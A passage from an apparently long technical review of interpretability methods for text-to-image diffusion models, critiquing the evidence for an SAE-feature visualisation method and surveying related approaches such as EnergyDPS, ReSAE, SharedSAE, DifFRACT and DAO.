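The results for feature 10331 are even better evidence that the starting images didn't already contain clear figures, though the paper doesn't make this argument. The same five starting images led to human figures at t = 621 and 381 but to plain images at t = 121. The plain images resemble the starting images, so any clear figures in the starting images should have been visible at t = 121 too. Something in the optimisation at the other two time-steps must have produced the figures.

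These replies apply only to the features concerned. The steered image for feature 27 already showed flowers, as did the optimised images. The paper doesn't describe the steered images for the features interpreted as roses, foam and inward perspective.

The control suggested for feature 27, starting the optimisation from images steered with a different feature, would also work here. Feature 9984 could be optimised from the five starting images made for feature 10331, and vice versa. Both features could also be optimised from five images generated from the same seeds without steering. Random noise would be a more neutral starting point, but it has so far failed in LVO. At one time-step per feature, the control would require 20 new images, or about 20 minutes on one A100.

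If diagonals and human figures still appear from the new starting images, the features must be responsible for them. If they appear only from the images that each feature steered, the agreement across seeds came from steering. If the new starting images lead to different but equally clear patterns with similar activations, that would suggest the features have further facets that did not appear from five starting images steered in the same direction. People who don't know which feature or starting image produced each picture should judge the results.

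A simpler test for feature 9984 could flip its own five starting images from left to right and run the optimisation again. If the strokes then run from the top right to the bottom left, their direction comes from the starting images. If they still run from the top left to the bottom right, it comes from the optimisation.

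## What the evidence leaves undecided, and other methods of 2026

Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude from a handful of units that many SAE features produce clear and consistent images, while most raw channels do not. How well the printed examples support this conclusion depends on how the researchers selected them.

### How the features were chosen

Szokalski and Modrzejewski say their evidence covers one fine-tuned model, one layer and the first 30 units of each kind. Elsewhere in the paper, the first 30 are only the calibration set. Of the six SAE features they interpret by name, only feature 14 belongs to that set. Features 9984, 10204, 10272, 10331 and 10538 come from far outside it, as does channel 1214. They don't say how they chose these units or how many others they examined.

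The six published cases cover about 0.03% of the dictionary's 20,480 features. Even if only one feature in a hundred produced a clear image, there would be about 200 to choose from. The published cases therefore show that LVO can produce legible pictures for some features, but they are very weak evidence about how many.

The five features from outside the calibration set have numbers within a range of 555, which is under 3% of the dictionary. Five features drawn at random would almost never fall so close together, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski probably examined a block of neighbouring features. If they looked at every feature in that range, they published about 1% of them, though they may have found many more clear cases.

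Selection also affects the comparison between raw channels and SAE features, because the two channels discussed in detail are failures and the two features are successes. The calibration set allows a fairer comparison, since both groups of 30 were narrowed in the same way. There, the raw channels produced trees and hills, a wood texture with a cavity, feathers and flowers. The SAE features produced diagonal green strokes, leaf-like shapes, faded flowers and soft reddish tones. From these descriptions alone, the SAE features don't seem more interpretable than the raw channels. They might still match their dataset examples better or stay more consistent across seeds, but the paper doesn't report this for most of the 12 units.

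Measuring a success rate would take little compute. At up to 15 images per unit and a minute per image, testing 100 random features and 100 random channels would take at most 50 hours on one A100, or a little over six hours on the eight that the study used. If 60 of the 100 features passed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. The count should include features without an activity peak, which LVO can't visualise.

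Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran no blind test. They say the field has no accepted measure of interpretability, and they leave a quantitative study for future work. But a test doesn't need such a measure if it asks people to make predictions. One group could describe what a unit's images have in common, without knowing whether the unit is a channel or an SAE feature. A second group could then use the description to guess which of two new pictures activates the unit more, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments on classifiers.

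The restriction to one fine-tuned model is harder to lift, because the SAE version of LVO needs a dictionary for every layer it examines. Yeung and colleagues have trained dictionaries on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures from 50,000 varied web captions, but only for the middle block.

### Maxima and typical inputs

Sampling features at random would not solve a problem that Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise about activation maximisation in general in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. People who ask what a feature responds to usually want to know what ordinary pictures look like when the feature is active, but the input with the highest activation may not look like any of them.

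A maximum can be far from a typical case. If the 16,384 entries of a Stable Diffusion latent were independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the most probable latent would be all zeros. But a typical latent would have a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) close to √16,384 = 128, and in practice no draw would come near zero. LVO's moment penalty guards against this case by pulling the standard deviation towards 1, though a latent can have the right mean and standard deviation and still be very unusual.

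Zhou and colleagues also describe a regulariser as a substitute for the distribution of natural images. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the feature's activation on the picture x, R(x) is the regulariser and λ is its weight, is the same as maximising exp(s(x) − λR(x)), in which the factor exp(−λR(x)) is the substitute. Using a total variation penalty therefore amounts to assuming that smooth pictures are the most common, and an optimised image may be smooth only because of that assumption.

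Their alternative is to look for a whole distribution of pictures. Let p be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, they choose the one closest to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over pictures drawn from q, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. To solve this, subtract β times the average activation from the divergence and minimise the result. At the minimum, log(q(x)/p(x)) must equal β·s(x) plus a constant, which gives

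q(x) = p(x) · exp(β·s(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is set so that the average activation reaches m. Each extra unit of activation multiplies a picture's probability by e^β relative to the others. Here is an invented example with β = 0.5:

| Activation s | Share of natural images | Share × exp(0.5·s) | Share under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 9% | 1.10 | 31.5% |
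| 10 | 1% | 1.48 | 42.6% |

The average activation rises from 0.55 to 5.8, but pictures with moderate activation remain well represented. As β grows, the pictures with the highest activation make up more of the total, so activation maximisation is the extreme case.

Keeping only the pictures whose activation exceeds a fixed cutoff, as dataset searches do, also raises the average activation. Zhou and colleagues compared such a cutoff with their formula in a toy model, a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves with a score that depends on direction, and matched the average score of the two methods. The table uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is unrelated to the total variation penalty on pixels.

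| Average score | Distance from p: cutoff | Distance from p: formula | Shift when the target rises by 0.08: cutoff | Shift when the target rises by 0.08: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The formula stays closer to p and changes less when the target moves slightly. Its closeness to p is unsurprising, since Zhou and colleagues chose the formula to minimise a closely related distance. In a separate comparison, they found that optimisation with a regulariser moved substantially away from p at the same average score. The size of that shift must depend on the regulariser they chose.

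Nobody can write down p for real pictures, so EnergyDPS approximates it with a diffusion model. At each step of generation, it feeds the model's estimate of the clean picture to the network under study and measures the feature's activation. It then computes the gradient of this activation with respect to the current noisy picture and adds a small multiple of that gradient to the sampler's usual update. Different starting noise leads to different pictures, so the method shows a range of inputs that excite the feature.

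They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision encoder that converts pictures into representations for other programs to use. The features came from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. For each of 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, they compared four pictures from EnergyDPS with four from MACO, a form of activation maximisation, and four from DiffExplainer, which searches for prompts. They tuned all three methods to reach roughly the same activation as the top four photographs in ImageNet. Four people and two AI models described what the pictures in each set had in common and scored its clarity from 1 to 4, without being told which method had produced the set.

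| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Disagreement between descriptions | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

An improvement of one point on a four-point scale is large, but part of it may come from picture quality, because the scale also measured how visually informative the images were. DiffExplainer's pictures scored almost as high as those from EnergyDPS on one automatic quality measure (6.75 against 6.78) but far lower on another (0.33 against 0.58), so it is hard to tell whether picture quality contributed. The raters also never had to predict anything, so all six could agree on a wrong description. The published ratings leave out real photographs, which did better than optimised images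 in the tests on classifiers.

EnergyDPS is slower than optimisation and uses more memory. Zhou and colleagues also concede that a preference for natural pictures can hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. For a unit in the U-Net, the formula would also have to fix the time-step and the prompt:

q(z_t) ∝ p_t(z_t | c) · exp(β · a_i(z_t, t, c))

where p_t is the distribution of noisy latents that the model itself produces at time-step t for the prompt c. Stable Diffusion draws from this distribution whenever it generates a picture, so a researcher could guide an ordinary run towards higher activation and stop it at t. The resulting latents should be much closer to those the model normally encounters than LVO's are, and β could keep the activation within its usual range. Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

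### Features that span the whole run

LVO treats each time-step separately, whereas ReSAE, a method from Yeung and colleagues, uses a dictionary that covers the whole run. A single list of feature activations describes what happens at one position of the feature map throughout the run. For the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, that list represents six sets of 1,280 activations, one for each recorded time-step.

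A dictionary trained directly on all 7,680 numbers would spend much of its capacity on content that simply persists. ReSAE therefore keeps the first set and replaces each later one with the part that a linear prediction from the previous set misses:

r_i = a_i − (W_i·a_{i−1} + b_i)

Suppose one channel has the values 10, 8 and 13 at three successive time-steps, and the best prediction of each value is 0.8 times the previous one. The predictions for the second and third values are 8 and 6.4, so ReSAE stores 10, followed by the prediction errors 0 and 6.6. The 6.6 shows that something new appeared at the third time-step. Of ReSAE's trained features, 64% had at least three fifths of their effect in a single transition between time-steps, compared with 4% for a dictionary trained on the raw activations.

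To test whether this reveals when a change happens, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 prompt pairs and four switching points. They then used a simple classifier to predict the switching point from the change in feature activations. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Correct, all features | Correct, five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, changes |
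|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| One dictionary for raw trajectories | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| One dictionary per time-step, trained on the changes | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One shared dictionary, applied to each time-step | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

Separate dictionaries did best with all features available, because each feature belongs to one time-step and so identifies it. But they can't be used to follow a feature through the run. ReSAE can, but it reconstructs the activations themselves less accurately than the other two dictionaries whose features span the run.

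LVO uses a dictionary from Cywiński and Deja, which is of the kind in the last row. Yeung and colleagues' result suggests that features from such dictionaries may reveal little about when something enters the image. This is only weak evidence, because they tested a different block and trained on different images.

TIDE, the study of diffusion transformers, also shares one dictionary across time-steps, but it rescales and shifts the autoencoder's input according to the time-step. Yeung and colleagues built their own version of this design and compared it with ReSAE on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes. They switched the class at one of three points during generation. Using five features, the switch point could be identified in 62% of cases with ReSAE and 54% with the TIDE-style dictionary. Using all features, it could be identified in 80% and 51% of cases. Much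 of the information came from the size of the change, since an early switch alters more of the picture. When they removed the effect of size, the two designs did equally well with five features.

Lei and Yao's SharedSAE uses one dictionary for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 time-steps. It has 10,240 features, of which 20 are active at each position. A small learned adapter for each block converts its activations to a common form, and a learned offset adjusts each feature for the time-step. SharedSAE left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate dictionaries of the kind Surkov and colleagues trained, and used 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. But the separate dictionaries ran in their original one-step setting, so the two methods were reconstructing different activations. The separate dictionaries were also more stable when the seed changed,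 with an overlap of 0.737 between the features selected for a concept, compared with 0.525 for SharedSAE.

The time-dependent offset explains little of SharedSAE's stability over time. When Lei and Yao retrained the model without it, the overlap between different ranges of time-steps fell only from 0.735 to 0.720. The features change over longer stretches. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between a concept's five strongest features at the start of generation and those at later steps fell from 0.746 to 0.485. A researcher who visualises one feature at several time-steps may therefore include steps at which the model no longer uses it for that concept.

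ReSAE features would suit LVO because each would need only one image for the whole denoising run. The activation to maximise would depend on six passes through the U-Net, so each update would take about six times the computation. A program could mix the same latent with six levels of noise, feed each mixture to the network at the matching time-step, and combine the results. However, the six mixtures would not form a real denoising run, and ReSAE was trained on real runs.

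### Optimising latents during generation

*Diffusion Mental Averages*, by Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, shows one way to optimise latents within the denoising run. The method aims to produce a single sharp picture of a model's typical cat, doctor or marriage. Averaging finished pictures produces only a blur, so the method brings many runs into agreement while the pictures are still forming.

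The method starts 1,000 runs from different noise with the same prompt. At each time-step, it averages the activations in the middle of the U-Net over all the runs, then applies 300 Adam updates to each latent to move its activations towards the average. The sampler then takes one ordinary step. This procedure repeats for the first 10 of 20 steps, and the sampler completes the rest without further adjustments. By then the runs have largely converged, and any of them can be used as the final picture. Visualising one concept takes about 10 hours on a consumer graphics card.

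Overwriting the middle activations with the average would be much faster, but Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues report that it often gives inconsistent pictures, because the skip connections still carry unconstrained information from other layers. Changing the latent instead affects every layer at once.

This method matches the average of a whole layer for a known concept, whereas LVO maximises one unit whose meaning is unknown. Because the average comes from the model's own runs, matching it is less likely to push activations to extremes. But the same alternation would work with a unit's activation as the objective. The sampler would then continue from each optimised latent, and a researcher could see whether the pattern survives in a finished picture or disappears as soon as normal denoising resumes.

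Another option would be to optimise the starting noise through every step at once. Researchers have optimised noise to improve picture quality and to generate rare concepts, but the gradient can become unstable over so many steps. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues avoid this by optimising at each time-step in turn.

### Transformers and the role of the prompt

Many newer text-to-image models use a transformer in place of the U-Net. Nothing in LVO's loop requires a U-Net, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested no other architecture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies features in one such transformer, FLUX.1[schnell], which generates a picture in four steps. It traces which earlier features and which parts of the prompt make a given feature fire, without using optimised images.

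FLUX.1[schnell] processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. In its first 19 blocks, the image and the text have separate weights and exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for 16 of these blocks, two per block, one for the image and one for the text. They then fixed the attention weights and the scaling inside the network at their values for a particular prompt and step. The input to a chosen feature is then a sum of contributions. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 2. Repeating the calculation for the largest contributors produces a graph of influences leading to the chosen feature.

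They built such graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. The text supplied 89.9% of the total influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. They checked this by suppressing the text features for "cat", which removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two. In a related model, FLUX.1[dev], the image's share of the influence rose from 22.1% to 93.9%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it rose only from 8.5% to 63.9%, so the prompt mattered for longer.

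If features in Stable Diffusion 1.5 depend on the prompt to a similar extent early in denoising, an image optimised at a high time-step with an empty prompt leaves out most of what normally activates the feature. LVO produced clear human figures for feature 10331 at t = 621, which could mean that the latent alone was enough to activate it, but the paper doesn't state which prompt the optimisation used. The U-Net also receives text differently from FLUX, so the FLUX percentages may not apply to it.

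The graphs can also reveal features that dataset examples would miss. In FLUX.1[schnell], the feature for a baseball bat received input from text features for "batter", "glove" and similar words, which don't fire on the word "bat". Mazur and colleagues suppressed these related features in 48 generations, and in 87.5% of them the object kept its shape but no longer looked like a baseball bat. Suppressing the features for "baseball bat" itself had this effect in only 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object. The people labelling the pictures didn't know which features had been suppressed.

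The advantage over simpler methods was smaller in another blind test. The model tends to draw stop signs in red even when the prompt asks for white. Suppressing the main feature for red, together with three others, gave the following results over eight prompts of this kind, with 30 seeds each:

| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No features suppressed | 36.2% | 0.8% |
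| Only the main feature suppressed | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Often active together with the main feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant, but the features from the graph destroyed the object less often. Choosing features that tend to fire together avoids building a graph, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100 data-centre graphics card.

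The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, earlier features account for only 46% of the input on average, and another 30% is error from the transcoders and from cutting the graph short. Mazur and colleagues describe their search for case studies as exploratory, but they report that they inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. Similar figures for LVO would make its examples much easier to interpret.

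### Descriptions in words

All the methods so far require a person to interpret pictures or lists of features. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations. Their system, DAO, reads one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network condenses the layer's activations into 64 vectors, which take the place of words in the input to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers about the finished pictures, based on 500,000 sets of activations.

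Some questions concerned details that the prompt had left open, such as the colour of a capital letter A when the prompt specified only the letter. Yamamoto and colleagues tested DAO on 6,000 questions about new pictures, after 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 steps. At every point it answered more accurately than a somewhat larger model that was given the partly finished picture. Its accuracy was low when they removed the activations or swapped them between questions, so it wasn't relying only on which answers were likely. Scene layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while answers about texture, clothing and colour improved a good deal later.

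As with other methods that read information out of a network, a correct answer from DAO doesn't show that the diffusion model uses that information. To test whether it does, Yamamoto and colleagues traced DAO's answers back to 1,375 components of the model, mostly attention heads. For each of five attributes, such as the colour of a door, they generated two pictures that differed in that attribute and swapped the outputs of the highest-ranked components.

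| Components exchanged | Chosen at random | Chosen using the partly finished picture | Chosen using DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

The percentages are the share of pictures in which the attribute changed to the other value. DAO evidently picks up information that affects the result. However, another language model judged both the answers and the pictures, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

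DAO describes the combined activity of a layer, so it can't replace a visualisation of one unit. A researcher might try giving it the activations with and without a single feature's contribution and comparing the answers. But DAO was trained on complete activations, and when it fails to answer a question, the researcher can't tell whether the information is missing or DAO can't read it.
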